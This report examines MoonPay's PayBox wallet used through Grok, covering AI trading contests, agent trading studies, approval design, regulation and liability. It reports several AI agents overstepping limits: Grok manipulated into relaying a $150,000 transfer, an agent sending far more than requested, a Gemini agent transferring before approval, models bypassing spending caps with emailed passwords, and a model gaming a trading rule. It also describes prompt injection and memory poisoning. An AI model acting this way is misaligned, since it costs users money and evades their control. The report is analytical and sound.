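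Borrowing made the losses much larger. In one trade that Nof1 describes, Claude bought Bitcoin at $108,026 with 20-fold leverage. The exchange would have closed the position if the price had fallen to about $103,972, less than 4% below the purchase price. Someone who buys SOL through PayBox without borrowing doesn't face this risk, since a 4% fall costs them 4%. The contest is more relevant to a user who borrows through Kamino to buy more crypto, or who trades perpetual futures if PayBox's Phoenix plugin offers them.

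Fees were another problem. In Nof1's early test runs, the models made so many quick trades that fees wiped out their small gains, so Nof1 rewrote the instructions to encourage fewer, larger trades. In the contest, Gemini still made 238 trades and paid $1,331 in fees. Qwen paid $1,654 on only 43 trades because its positions were much larger.

### How much was luck?

Claude was up 23% on 20 October and finished down 31%. By 27 October, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money, but in the last week Qwen lost almost 40% of its balance and DeepSeek almost half. If the contest had ended a week earlier, it would have looked like evidence that some AI models are brilliant traders. Nof1 warned that early success might be luck and that a single short run couldn't identify the best model. Sina notes that the contest didn't compare the models' results with simply holding Bitcoin.

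A second round, from 20 November to early December 2025, used tokens that follow US technology stocks, so it is weaker evidence about crypto. Eight models each received $10,000 for each of four contests. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of the money overall, according to a Bloomberg article reprinted by ThinkAdvisor (2026). Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% in the contest where models could see their rivals' results and 12.1% across all four.

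Grok models went from fourth of six to first of eight in about a month. The Grok version, the market and the rules all changed between the two contests, so neither result is a good guide to how the current Grok would trade someone's crypto. Qwen won the first round with 43 trades but made 1,418 in the later contest, where Grok made 158.

The blog Flat Circle compared 11 such trading contests. Every one had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two. A contest can easily produce a profitable model by chance. If each of six models had a one-in-four chance of a lucky profit, and their results were independent, at least one would make money 82% of the time (1 − 0.75⁶).

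Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg that simply giving a language model money and letting it trade is "not a thing yet". Nof1 has planned another season with web search and more time for the models to reason, but the season hadn't started by late November 2026.

Neither of PayBox's main protections would have prevented these losses. With Always Ask, Gemini's owner would have had to approve about 14 trades a day, usually with no better idea than Gemini of where prices were going. A spending limit restricts how much goes into a trade, but not how far the price then falls.

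### Trials with thousands of agents

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) studied two trading systems that their own research group built. In the first, users put real ether into 3,505 vaults, and a Qwen model traded it for 21 days in February and March 2026. The agents could choose from 12 memecoins, tokens whose prices depend mostly on online popularity. 16.2% of the vaults made a profit, and the median vault lost about half its money.

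Users' combined loss was much smaller, since they withdrew 4,589 of the 4,984 ether they deposited. Larger vaults may have done better, or some users may have withdrawn money before the agent traded it.

This system charged an unusually high fee of 2.3% per swap. An agent that kept swapping its whole balance would lose half of it to fees after 30 swaps, even if prices never moved. At 0.5% per swap, it would take about 138 swaps to lose half. A Grok user who trades once a month can mostly ignore these fees, but they matter a lot in Autonomous mode.

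The agents also tended to buy the same tokens. On 1 March, 1,544 vaults bought the same token within an hour. Heavy buying pushes up the price of a small token, so the last buyers pay the most. Something similar could happen if many Grok users asked which small token to buy and got the same answer.

The second system ran from June to August 2026 and mostly used pretend money at real prices. Its agents traded perpetual futures and did worse than ordinary human traders on the same exchange. Over one four-day period, 41% of the agents' trades made money, compared with 50% of the humans'. Over a week, 15% of the agents and 53% of the human accounts were in profit.

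The agents typically used about 5x leverage whether the market was calm or volatile. Of 6,400 positions, 205 ended in liquidation, and these accounted for 74% of gross losses.

Asking the agents to calculate the risk didn't help. Some worked out how far the price could move before liquidation, then took positions of the same size anyway. Of the positions where they did this calculation, 5.8% were liquidated, compared with 1.2% of the others. Barton and colleagues think the agents did the calculation when they were already planning an aggressive trade. Grok users who ask for the liquidation price of a Kamino loan should therefore decide for themselves whether the loan is too large.

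Clear instructions may help. In the first system, owners who gave specific numbers were 4.2 times as likely as the typical owner to make a profit. The 87 owners who used only the on-screen controls and never chatted with their agent were the most successful group, with 41% in profit. Owners chose how to use the system, so the successful ones may just have been more careful traders. Even so, Grok can go wrong in far fewer ways when told to "swap $100 of PYUSD to SOL" than when told to "grow my savings".

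### Would a newer model trade better?

Barton and colleagues replayed 416 real trading situations with several leading models and found no statistically clear difference in the quality of their decisions. *When Agents Trade* (2025), a live test in crypto and stock markets, found that the software around a model affected results more than the model did.

*LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (November 2026) reports more encouraging results. Its agents traded on disguised data, which should make it hard for a model to recognise a past market and remember what happened next. In one experiment with eight agents per model, Claude Opus 5.5 gained an average of 20.9%, Kimi K3 gained 13.1% and GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.5%. The gap between Opus and GPT was too large to be explained by chance alone. But individual Kimi agents' results ranged from a 15.7% loss to a 25% gain, so someone using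 a single agent could have had a very different result from the average.

Running a model also costs money. In another experiment, Claude Fable 5.1 gained 7.3% on average, and each agent cost $20.75 to run at list prices. On a $100 balance, the gain would have been $7.30. Grok users generally don't pay model costs for each trade, but a subscription bought mainly to trade small amounts is also a cost of trading.

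Simple rules can also produce good results. *Fin-Analyst at FinMMEval 2026 Task 3* (2026) describes an entry in a live trading contest whose Bitcoin agent followed fixed rules instead of a language model's judgement. Between 11 May and 29 June 2026, the agent lost 5.3%, while holding Bitcoin would have lost about 23%. The agent did well in May by betting on falling prices, then lost part of its lead in late June.

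*Agent4Crypto* (2026), a simulation with $1 million of pretend money, averages five runs of each strategy to reduce the role of luck. However, it charges only 0.1% per trade, so a strategy that trades often could do well there and still lose money at the prices a PayBox user pays.

### Agents that sent money to the wrong person

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes two large losses. In one, an attacker manipulated Grok into passing a transfer instruction to Bankrbot, a trading bot with direct access to a crypto wallet. Bankrbot sent the attacker three billion DRB tokens, worth about $150,000. The case involved Grok's account on X, not PayBox or Grok Bot.

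Nothing checked whether the wallet's owner had authorised the payment's recipient and amount. Such a check works however the attacker persuades the AI, because it depends only on those two details.

Always Ask would have stopped this transfer unless the owner approved it. A $50 limit per transaction would also have blocked it, although the attacker might then have tried many smaller transfers. A list of permitted recipients would have given better protection.

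The second loss was apparently an accident. A stranger asked an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde for 4 SOL, worth about $320. The agent instead sent its entire holding of another token, about 52 million units. Its operator valued them at $450,000, about 1,400 times what the stranger had asked for.

A $500 limit would have allowed the requested payment and blocked the actual one, as long as the software valued the token correctly. Always Ask would probably have helped too, but the owner would have needed to notice the amount. Most people wouldn't know what 52,000,000 of an unfamiliar token is worth, and MoonPay doesn't say whether PayBox's approval screen shows the dollar value of every token.

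An agent can also exceed its approval even when no one attacks it. In *Bank-World* (2026), a test in a simulated bank, a Gemini agent had permission to transfer $43,650. It then found evidence that the right amount was $51,800 and asked a manager for a new approval, but sent the larger amount before the manager answered. The manager approved it about three minutes later. In another attempt, the agent waited for the answer.

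PayBox should prevent this mistake under Always Ask, since MoonPay says any change to the amount requires a new approval. The transfer in the simulated bank went through because the software didn't enforce such a rule.

PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of ten leading models bypassed users' policies to raise spending caps when they could read one-time passwords in the user's email. PayBox requires a passkey to change permissions, and Grok can't read a passkey from an inbox. The result is still a good reason not to give an AI access to the codes that protect other financial accounts.

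### What public posts add to the risk

Grok can draw on public posts on X, which anyone can write, so an attacker doesn't need access to a user's account or device to get text to Grok. A post could contain a planted instruction, which is a form of prompt injection, or just lies. If hundreds of accounts praise a worthless token, Grok might recommend it even without a hidden instruction.

Always Ask protects well against a planted instruction to send $500 to a stranger, because the user sees an unexpected request and can deny it. It protects much less against false praise that sways Grok's recommendation, because the user asked for a recommendation and the purchase on the approval screen matches it. A spending limit caps the loss in both cases if it also covers repeated transactions.

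Tokens linked to AI agents need particular care. Researchers at IC3, an academic group that studies cryptocurrencies, surveyed more than 1,900 projects and found that most AI-agent platforms showed no clear evidence of trading autonomously. Token holders had lost a combined $191.7 million, while the top 1% took 81.4% of the gains, according to The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence*. A confident post about such a token could easily influence both Grok and the person using it.

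Agents that remember past conversations are also vulnerable to attackers planting false information in their memory. An agent may act on that information days later, when the original text is no longer visible. Tech Brew (2025) reported on research into financial attacks on an open-source agent system. Himanshu Tyagi, co-founder of the AI company Sentient, told the outlet that autonomous agents bring "many new attack vectors that people have not thought about". The system studied wasn't Grok, so the research doesn't show whether the same attacks would work through PayBox.

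A user can reduce the risk by researching a token in one conversation and making the trade in another, specifying the exact token and amount. The second conversation won't include the posts Grok read in the first, although Grok could still carry something over if its memory is on. Adding PayBox to Grok Bot would expose it to even more untrusted text, since Grok Bot can also work with emails and websites.

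### Do approvals catch mistakes?

Always Ask works only if the person approving the transaction notices that something is wrong. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested how the wording of a request affects this, using AI models as the approvers. In its example, an agent asked for approval to email a report to the user's boss but left out a second, hidden recipient, and all 15 approvers accepted. When the approvers saw details generated from the actual email, with both recipients listed, all 15 refused.

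People may not do as well as those 15 models, which read every line each time. A person may only glance at the amount before touching the sensor. The experiment also used email addresses, which are much easier to recognise than a 44-character Solana address. Still, it suggests that users should trust the details on PayBox's approval screen over Grok's summary in the chat, as long as PayBox takes those details from the transaction itself.

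*Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (2026) argues that even accurate details in a wallet may not show what a signature lets other people do later. It proves, within its model, that a safe authorisation must restrict the recipient, the total amount and the time of payment. An ordinary $100 transfer generally meets these conditions, unlike the unlimited withdrawal permission that many apps request.

Repeated prompts probably make people less careful. Gemini's 238 trades in Alpha Arena would have meant 238 approval screens in 17 days, most of them similar. MoonPay's announcements don't mention any test of whether PayBox users notice a changed amount or address, or how their attention changes over time.

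Small lapses add up when an attacker can keep trying. If a user has a 90% chance of catching each bad request, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 65%. This is a good reason to keep the wallet's balance low even with Always Ask on.

### The case for PayBox's design

Much of this evidence supports keeping the controls outside the AI model. Written instructions can fail even when nobody is attacking. In one of Nof1's tests, a rule barred a model from choosing "hold" more than three times in a row. The model submitted a meaningless change of plan, then went back to holding. A program that checks the transaction itself is harder to get around this way.

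*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends putting spending caps, approved recipients and time limits as close to the wallet as possible. PayBox broadly does this, because Grok has to send it a request and can't change the user's limits. The approach would matter most in Autonomous mode.

The limits still have to be strict enough. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for AI payment controls, includes a policy that allows payments of up to $50,000 to anyone, including a thief. Its stricter policies name the allowed recipients, and some add a daily cap. MoonPay's guides mention neither a recipient list for ordinary transfers nor a daily cap.

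Separate controls also give users more say than some AI assistants do. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June of that year. Claude users could turn off an automatic AI review of actions only by always allowing a tool or blocking it completely. Claude Cowork users couldn't revoke access to a folder after granting it. The study didn't cover Grok. Users can revoke an assistant's access from PayBox's dashboard, whatever controls the assistant offers.

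Hiding the private key prevents Grok from leaking it or using it in another app, where PayBox's limits wouldn't apply. It wouldn't have prevented the Bankr or Lobstar Wilde losses, because neither depended on a stolen key. In both cases, software that could move the money sent it to the wrong person.

MoonPay also advertises that users don't have to copy addresses between tabs. This helps with swaps and purchases, where PayBox can use the user's own wallet address. Copying is risky because malware can replace an address on the clipboard, and a payment to the wrong address usually can't be reversed. A payment to another person still requires that person's address, and if Grok takes it from a post or a web page, the user needs to check it as carefully as one they had pasted themselves.

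## Which financial rules apply, and to which company?

MoonPay's licences cover selling crypto, but not PayBox. PayBox comes from another company in the group, Launchpad Limited, which tells customers that its services are unregulated. A Grok user who buys $100 of PYUSD therefore pays a regulated company, then uses an unregulated company's software to store and swap the tokens.

No regulator has publicly ruled on PayBox. It is unclear whether the law would treat its wallets as self-custodial, or whether an AI assistant that recommends and then prepares a trade is acting as an adviser.

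Everything above is about Grok. PayBox's contract would be the same in Grok Bot, but a Bot that trades while its user is away would look more like a manager of other people's money.

### Which MoonPay company does what

A financial licence belongs to a particular company, not a brand. MoonPay sells crypto through six companies, depending on where the customer lives:

| Service | Company | Status |
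|---|---|---|
| Buying crypto in the US | MoonPay USA LLC | State licences |
| Buying in the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein | MoonPay Europe B.V. | Authorised under MiCA, the EU's crypto law |
| Buying in the UK | MoonPay (UK) Limited | Registered with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) |
| Buying in Canada | MoonPay Canada Inc. | Registered |
| Buying in Australia | MoonPay AUS Pty Ltd | Registered |
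| Buying in other supported countries | MoonPay Jersey Ltd | Registered in Jersey |
| Using PayBox anywhere | Launchpad Limited, British Virgin Islands | Unregulated, according to its terms |

When a user in Texas asks to "onramp $100 into PYUSD," MoonPay USA takes the dollars and Launchpad provides the wallet software. If the user then swaps the PYUSD for SOL, MoonPay USA, the licensed company, has no obvious role.

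MoonPay's terms for Launchpad also bar people from using PayBox on behalf of a business, so someone who had Grok pay their company's bills through PayBox would be breaking the contract.

### Checking the licences

In a June press release, MoonPay (2026) said it holds a New York BitLicense, a New York trust charter, money transmitter licences across the United States and MiCA authorisation. The evidence supports this.

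New York requires many crypto businesses to hold a BitLicense. The Block's *MoonPay to offer direct crypto services in all 50 US states* reported that the state's financial regulator had granted one to MoonPay, and that only 34 firms had received one since 2015. Most other states regulate crypto sellers as money transmitters, which are companies that move money for customers. The Paypers' *MoonPay granted BitLicence and Money Transmitter Licence in New York* reported 46 money transmitter licences outside New York.

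The trust charter belongs to another company, MoonPay Trust Company, LLC. MoonPay (2025) announced that New York had authorised this company to hold customers' crypto and arrange large private trades. However, PayBox users have no contract with it.

France's financial markets regulator, the AMF, lists three services permitted under the EU authorisation in its official register entry, *Moonpay Europe B.V*: exchanging crypto for money, exchanging one crypto token for another, and transferring crypto for clients. The company obtained its authorisation in the Netherlands and can use it across the EU.

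The Dutch regulator, the AFM, also names several services that need authorisation but don't appear in MoonPay's French entry, including advising on crypto, managing portfolios and passing on clients' orders. The entry doesn't include custody either.

MoonPay's UK registration concerns controls against money laundering. It doesn't mean the FCA has approved MoonPay's products.

### Could PayBox need a licence anyway?

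Regulators look at what a service does, so Launchpad can't make one unregulated just by describing it that way. Launchpad's terms state that PayBox isn't a custodian, money transmitter, broker or exchange, because money never passes through it. The strength of that claim depends largely on who controls the keys.

Under 2019 guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, a wallet company is generally a money transmitter if it has complete, independent control of its customers' crypto, but not if the customers keep control. PayBox's servers can almost certainly sign transactions without the user's device. If their operator could make them sign any transaction, PayBox would look more like a custodian. If the secure enclaves reject every transaction outside the user's limits, MoonPay has a much better argument that it isn't a money transmitter.

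Other laws use similar tests:

- **New York** regulates companies that have "custody or control" of virtual currency on others' behalf, according to Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus*.
- **The EU** includes control of private keys in its definition of custody, but MiCA's introduction exempts companies that only provide non-custodial wallet software.
- **The British Virgin Islands**, Launchpad's home, has required crypto exchange, transfer and custody businesses to register since 2023. Launchpad can be unregulated there only if PayBox does none of these things.

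Regulators may well accept that PayBox is self-custodial, since users can export their keys and leave. But if an EU regulator decided it was custodial, MoonPay Europe's authorisation wouldn't help, because it doesn't cover custody.

### What SpaceXAI, Kamino and the user do

Grok turns the user's words into a request and sends it to PayBox, which the user has connected. SpaceXAI doesn't sell, hold or lend the crypto. If any financial rules apply to SpaceXAI's role, they are most likely those on advice and on passing along orders.

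Kamino is much closer to a regulated business, because its program takes deposits and makes loans. But a regulator can't fine a program, so it would have to look for people with enough influence to be held responsible, such as those who change the code, set the liquidation thresholds or receive the cut of borrowers' interest.

People don't normally need a licence to trade with their own money, but they may owe tax. In the United States, exchanging one token for another counts as selling the first. An AI that makes 20 swaps for its user creates 20 sales to report, even if each gain is only a few cents. Launchpad's terms make the user responsible for tax, and Launchpad won't provide tax reports.

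### US rules for wallet software

The two federal agencies that matter most here are the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities such as shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts. Both made compliance easier for wallet developers in 2026, but neither addressed wallets that take instructions from an AI.

On 13 April, SEC staff published a statement on software that helps people trade crypto securities from self-custodial wallets. The software's provider doesn't have to register as a broker if it meets twelve conditions. Markets Media's *SEC Provides Safe Harbor for Digital Asset User Interfaces* (2026) reproduces the text. The table compares some of the conditions with what is known about PayBox in Grok.

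| SEC staff condition | PayBox in Grok |
|---|---|
| Users can change the default trade settings | MoonPay's guides don't mention a way to change the slippage limit |
| Users can see other available routes for a trade | Unknown |
| The interface doesn't call a route the "best price" or "most reliable" | Grok could easily do so |
| The software that prepares trades follows published, objective rules that others can verify | PayBox's software might, but a language model doesn't |
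| The provider discloses any trading venue it owns | MoonPay owns DFlow but hasn't disclosed whether PayBox uses it |
| Fees don't depend on the token or route | PayBox has no published fee |

Some of these answers depend on whether Grok counts as part of the interface. A traditional wallet has buttons and menus for choosing the token, amount and price. In PayBox, Grok interprets the user's sentence and fills in those details. MoonPay could argue that its interface begins only when PayBox receives the request. A regulator might treat Grok and PayBox as one system because users experience them as one.

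The statement also excludes providers that have access to users' funds, give investment advice, arrange financing or route orders. Offering Kamino loans could count as arranging financing, at least if the loan or collateral involves a security. Autonomous mode also fits poorly, because the statement covers trades that the user initiates and specifies. An instruction like "Buy $50 of this token every Monday" may still qualify, but "Buy whatever looks good" probably doesn't.

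MoonPay's claim that its wallets are self-custodial matters here too. The SEC staff's statement doesn't address custodial wallets that control users' private keys, as Latham & Watkins' *SEC Staff Issues Statement on Broker-Dealer Registration for Cryptoasset Securities Interfaces* (2026) notes. The law firm WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Issues Broker-Dealer Registration Guidance for Certain User Interfaces* (2026) finds that the statement leaves open several questions about custody structures, identity checks and DeFi.

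However, the statement may not matter for most PayBox trades, because it covers only securities. The SEC's current leadership doesn't consider most crypto tokens to be securities, so an ordinary swap of PYUSD for SOL probably falls outside broker rules. But the twelve conditions would matter much more if PayBox users in the United States could trade tokens representing company shares.

The statement also expires after five years unless the SEC acts first, and it is the staff's view rather than a binding rule.

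### Perpetual futures

The CFTC's relief for wallets is even narrower. On 17 March 2026, its staff wrote to Phantom, which makes a popular Solana wallet. Cooley's *CFTC Issues No-Action Relief to Self-Custodial Crypto-Wallet Application* (2026) says the staff won't recommend action against Phantom for failing to register as an introducing broker, a firm that brings customers to futures trading companies.

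Bloomberg Government's *CFTC Says Crypto Wallet Software Developer Can Facilitate Trades* (2026) reports that the CFTC's no-action relief for Phantom, a crypto wallet developer, concerns trading through companies and exchanges registered with the agency. The relief requires Phantom's role to remain passive and doesn't address futures on DeFi exchanges, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the CFTC's New No-Action Relief Really Means for Self-Custody Crypto Wallets* (2026).

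MoonPay couldn't simply rely on Phantom's letter, since such letters normally protect only the company that requested them. The letter would be even less useful to MoonPay if PayBox's Phoenix plugin offered perpetual futures, because Phoenix is a DeFi exchange.

A company that runs a trading interface can face charges over tokens it didn't create. In 2024, Uniswap Labs paid the CFTC $175,000 to settle charges over leveraged tokens that people could trade through its website but that another company had created.

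### The stalled market bill

Congress has not settled the question either. The CLARITY Act would create a federal framework for crypto markets, but on 15 September the Senate rejected a motion to take it up, as reported in NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). The vote was 49 to 50, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). The bill was still pending in late October.

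Regulators are trying to fill the gap. The CFTC has turned to an existing law for some authority over ordinary crypto trading, according to Law360's *CFTC Outlines Creative Path To Crypto Oversight*, although experts expect state governments to scrutinise the plan. On 18 August, the SEC proposed rules for how projects can offer certain crypto investments without the usual registration, as Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes New "Regulation Crypto Assets"* (2026) explains. Those rules therefore wouldn't settle whether PayBox is a broker.

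### Why lending is closed in four places

MoonPay hasn't explained why it excludes people in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia from Kamino lending. The reasons below are inferences from the law in each place.

MoonPay runs a separate regulated business in each of the four, and a dispute over lending could put valuable licences there at risk. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because MoonPay also has a separate company in Canada, and Canada isn't on the published list of exclusions.

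**United States.** The most likely reason is that regulators have treated some crypto lending products as unregistered securities. In 2022, the lending company BlockFi agreed to pay $50 million to the SEC and $50 million to 32 states. BlockFi took customers' crypto, decided how to use it and paid them interest. An ordinary Kamino pool works differently, since a program sets the rate and no company chooses the loans. A Kamino vault, which PayBox may use instead, is closer to BlockFi because a curator decides where the money goes.

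States could also apply their consumer lending laws, which often require lenders to have a licence. It's hard to say who would need one when thousands of anonymous people fund a loan.

The GENIUS Act of 2025, the federal stablecoin law, is a less likely reason. It bars stablecoin issuers from paying interest to people just for holding or using their tokens. Circle issues USDC, but Kamino's borrowers pay the interest, so the ban doesn't seem to apply.

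US law does not clearly rule out this kind of product either. In September 2025, Coinbase began offering many of its American customers USDC lending through Morpho, another DeFi protocol. MoonPay's exclusion therefore seems to reflect caution more than a definite ban.

**European Union.** MiCA leaves crypto lending to national law, so MoonPay Europe can't offer loans across the EU under a single authorisation, as it can with crypto sales. It might have to examine the rules in 27 countries, which is a good reason to exclude the whole EU from lending at first.

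MiCA also bars issuers of stablecoins like USDC from paying interest on them. The ban also covers authorised crypto companies that provide services related to these stablecoins. Interest on Kamino comes from borrowers, so it is unclear whether the ban would apply, but a regulated company might not want to risk breaking it.

MiCA doesn't cover DeFi services that are fully decentralised and have no intermediary, according to its introduction. A regulator could reasonably decide that this service isn't fully decentralised, because Kamino has a Risk Council that can vote to shrink loans and PayBox adds a company between the user and the program.

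Launchpad's location creates another problem. Anyone providing crypto services in the EU needs authorisation, as the AFM's *Crypto companies* explains. A company outside the EU can serve a customer who approaches it entirely on their own initiative, but it can't rely on this exception if it advertises to Europeans. If regulators decided that PayBox was a crypto service, MoonPay's advertising could rule out the exception.

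**United Kingdom.** Since October 2023, an authorised or registered company has had to be involved in advertising crypto to people in the UK. New customers must also see risk warnings, answer questions about whether the product suits them and wait 24 hours before investing. The rules can apply to a foreign company whose advertising reaches the UK.

This would be awkward for a service that promises to complete a loan in one conversation. MoonPay (UK)'s FCA registration lets it promote its own services but not approve Launchpad's advertisements.

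MoonPay may exclude only lending because UK law could treat a lending pool as a collective investment scheme, in which people pool money for someone else to manage. Companies face strict limits on selling such schemes to the public. In January 2025, the government exempted staking, in which people lock up tokens to help run a blockchain, but not lending. The advertising rules don't explain why MoonPay would exclude only lending, because they also cover ordinary crypto purchases.

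A broader UK regime is due to start on 25 October 2027. It will require authorisation for activities such as arranging crypto trades and safeguarding customers' tokens, and the FCA has consulted on rules for lending. The new rules could eventually give MoonPay a clear way to offer Kamino in the UK, but they could also bring PayBox under regulation.

Australia's financial regulator sued Block Earner over a product that offered fixed returns on crypto. A judge decided in 2024 that the company had needed a financial services licence for it, but an appeal court reversed that decision in 2025. Kamino's product is different because its rates vary and are set by a program, but the dispute still gave MoonPay a reason to be careful.

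### When does Grok become an adviser?

Grok is least likely to count as an adviser when the user has already decided what to do. Consider three requests:

1. "Swap $100 of PYUSD to SOL."
2. "I have $500. What should I buy?"
3. "Invest $50 a week however you think best."

Grok carries out a decision in the first case and recommends one in the second. In the third, the user leaves the decision entirely to Grok, much as a client does with a portfolio manager. PayBox could process all three, and its Autonomous mode would let Grok carry out the third without further approval.

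US law defines an investment adviser as someone who gives advice about securities as a business and for compensation. Advice to buy a token representing company shares could meet that definition, but advice to buy SOL probably doesn't if SOL isn't a security. A paid Grok subscription might count as compensation, although SpaceXAI could argue that it sells a general assistant, not investment advice. The law also exempts publishers that give everyone the same general commentary, but SpaceXAI would find it harder to claim this exemption if Grok based its answer on one user's savings and debts.

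The EU's crypto rules, known as MiCA, are potentially stricter because they cover advice on crypto that isn't a security. MiCA defines advice as a personalised recommendation to a client. If a user tells Grok about their income and Grok recommends putting $500 into SOL, the answer may look personalised. Giving advice and managing a client's crypto at one's own discretion both require authorisation. But no public decision applies these rules to Grok, and regulators would first have to decide whether SpaceXAI was providing a financial service to clients.

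MoonPay has tried to keep itself out of this question through Launchpad's terms, under which the AI is a third party's software, its answers aren't MoonPay's advice, and its instructions count as the user's own. A regulator wouldn't have to treat these terms as decisive, but they reflect how the product works, since MoonPay doesn't write Grok's recommendations and SpaceXAI doesn't sign the transactions. A user could therefore receive a service much like a brokerage's without either company accepting the duties of a broker.

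Regulators have begun to warn about AI agents, but these warnings don't settle who needs a licence. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, noted in December 2025 that agents may act without human approval or go beyond what the user intended. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, warned investors in March 2025 about relying on public AI tools, which are generally not authorised to give investment advice. The SEC staff's statement on wallet software doesn't mention AI in its main text.

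### Is wallet software an intermediary?

Crypto companies argue that this kind of software isn't a broker, because the user chooses the trade, controls the wallet and deals directly with a program on the blockchain. They say the software only translates the user's choice into code. The DeFi Education Fund, an industry group, wants the SEC to define "broker" narrowly for this reason. A US court accepted a similar argument in 2024, when it dismissed the SEC's claim that Coinbase had acted as an unregistered broker through its self-custodial wallet.

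But whoever designs the interface influences the trade, even if the user has the final say. Most people accept the default exchange and slippage limit, and they can't choose a cheaper route if the interface doesn't show it. A company can also earn more by steering users toward its own exchange. The SEC staff seems to have shared this concern, since several of the twelve conditions restrict how an interface presents routes and how its provider earns money.

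This objection to the industry's argument is stronger for Grok than for an ordinary wallet. A website can show ten exchanges side by side, while a chat assistant may offer one suggestion with a short reason. The user still approves the trade but may have done little to shape it. The industry's argument is strongest for precise requests under Always Ask and weakest for open-ended requests in Autonomous mode.

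A future SEC could also reverse the April statement. Carlton Fields' *SEC Staff Clarifies Broker-Dealer Status of Self-Custody Wallet Interface Providers* (2026) describes the statement as itself a reversal of SEC policy under former chairman Gary Gensler.

### Identity checks

The company that sells the crypto has to identify the buyer, so MoonPay checks identity at the first purchase rather than when someone opens a PayBox account. Launchpad can still suspend a PayBox user who refuses to provide documents it asks for.

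Europeans who buy more than €1,000 of crypto may have to prove that they control their PayBox wallet. EU rules on crypto transfers require this check when a company sends more than that amount to a customer's self-custodial wallet, and PayBox wallets presumably count if they are as self-custodial as MoonPay says. MoonPay might ask the user to sign a message with the wallet or send a small test payment from it.

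Grok shouldn't be part of these checks. PayBox lets users store identity documents as secrets that an AI can read, but Launchpad doesn't verify them or submit them to MoonPay. Storing a passport in PayBox therefore doesn't complete the identity check.

### Sanctions screening

Sanctions bar companies from dealing with certain countries, people and organisations, whether or not the companies have a financial licence. MoonPay says PayBox is available worldwide except in sanctioned countries. Launchpad's terms list Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, and any other country under a US, UN, EU or UK embargo.

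The terms are stricter than current US law. The United States has lifted its general embargoes on Sudan and Syria, but the terms still exclude both. They also exclude citizens of the named countries wherever they live, so a Syrian citizen in Canada couldn't use PayBox without breaking the contract.

Launchpad has the right to screen addresses and refuse to sign, which could stop Grok from paying a sanctioned address it found in a post on X. But the terms say only that Launchpad "may" screen transactions, so users can't assume it checks every one. American users have particular reason to be careful, because the US Treasury can penalise someone for a prohibited payment even if they didn't know the recipient was under sanctions.

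Screening is less effective for a lending pool. PayBox can check the address of Kamino's program before a user deposits $500 of USDC, but it can't identify who will borrow the money the next day.

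## Who bears the loss when a trade goes wrong?

Users bear most losses. They are most likely to get a refund if they paid MoonPay by card and the crypto never arrived, because they can dispute the charge with their card provider. Once a transfer is on the blockchain, neither MoonPay nor the company behind Grok can undo it, and both companies' contracts leave nearly all the risk with the user. US law limits what people lose when a thief takes money from their bank account, but it isn't settled whether the same law covers a crypto wallet.

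The four cases below involve Grok. Grok Bot has its own terms, which are even less favourable to the user.

MoonPay tells users to take card disputes to their card provider and warns that nobody can reverse a blockchain transaction. PayBox can't yet pay shops by card, so for now the advice about cards mainly helps people who buy crypto from MoonPay.

### What the contracts say

A trade can involve several contracts. Grok's is the *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 27 October, which calls the company behind Grok SpaceXSI (SpaceX Super Intelligence). Cursor's *Grok Bot Terms* add to a customer's main agreement for that product.

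| Contract | Who answers for the AI's actions | Limit on what the company pays | Where disputes go |
|---|---|---|---|
| PayBox (Launchpad Limited) | The user | Nothing, with narrow exceptions | Arbitration seated in the British Virgin Islands |
| Buying crypto from MoonPay in the US | The user, for any order placed with their login | The asset's value or $20,000, whichever is lower | Arbitration or small claims court |
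| Grok | The user | $100 or what the user has paid, whichever is higher | Courts in two Texas counties |
| Grok Bot | The user, even for actions they didn't authorise | Nothing, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Set by the main agreement |

MoonPay's PayBox terms rule out refunds for fraud or mistakes. They also exclude liability for lost crypto even if Launchpad was negligent or broke the contract. The exceptions are fraud by Launchpad, death or injury, and any liability that the law doesn't let a company limit.

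Arbitration makes small claims against Launchpad impractical. The user has to try to negotiate for 30 days, then bring an individual case under the rules of the London Court of International Arbitration. The registration fee alone has been close to £2,000 in recent years, far more than a $100 claim could recover. A written complaint is free, and Launchpad says it aims to answer within 30 days.

MoonPay's US terms are easier on customers. They allow claims in small claims court, and a new customer can opt out of arbitration by writing to MoonPay within 30 days of first agreeing to it. But these terms cover buying, selling and swapping through MoonPay's own service and don't mention PayBox.

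Grok's terms expressly cover actions involving financial institutions. Users have one year to bring a claim under federal law and two years and a day to bring one under state law. People in Europe have different terms, which provide for Irish law and courts and include the consumer protections of their home country.

The Grok built into X is covered by X's terms, not SpaceXSI's. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) explains that since 9 October users have been responsible for features that act autonomously for them. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, reports in its *Provision record* (2026) that a May version of X's terms capped X's liability at $100 or six months of fees, whichever was higher.

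### Case 1: Grok buys the wrong token and the user approves it

Suppose a user asks Grok to buy $200 of a popular token. Grok picks another token with the same name, which is possible because anyone can create a token with any name. The approval screen shows the wrong token's address, and the user approves the purchase without checking the address.

Nobody can reverse the trade, but the user may be able to swap the token back. If each swap costs 0.5%, a mistaken $200 trade costs the user about $2. If the token is a scam that nobody will buy, the user loses the whole $200.

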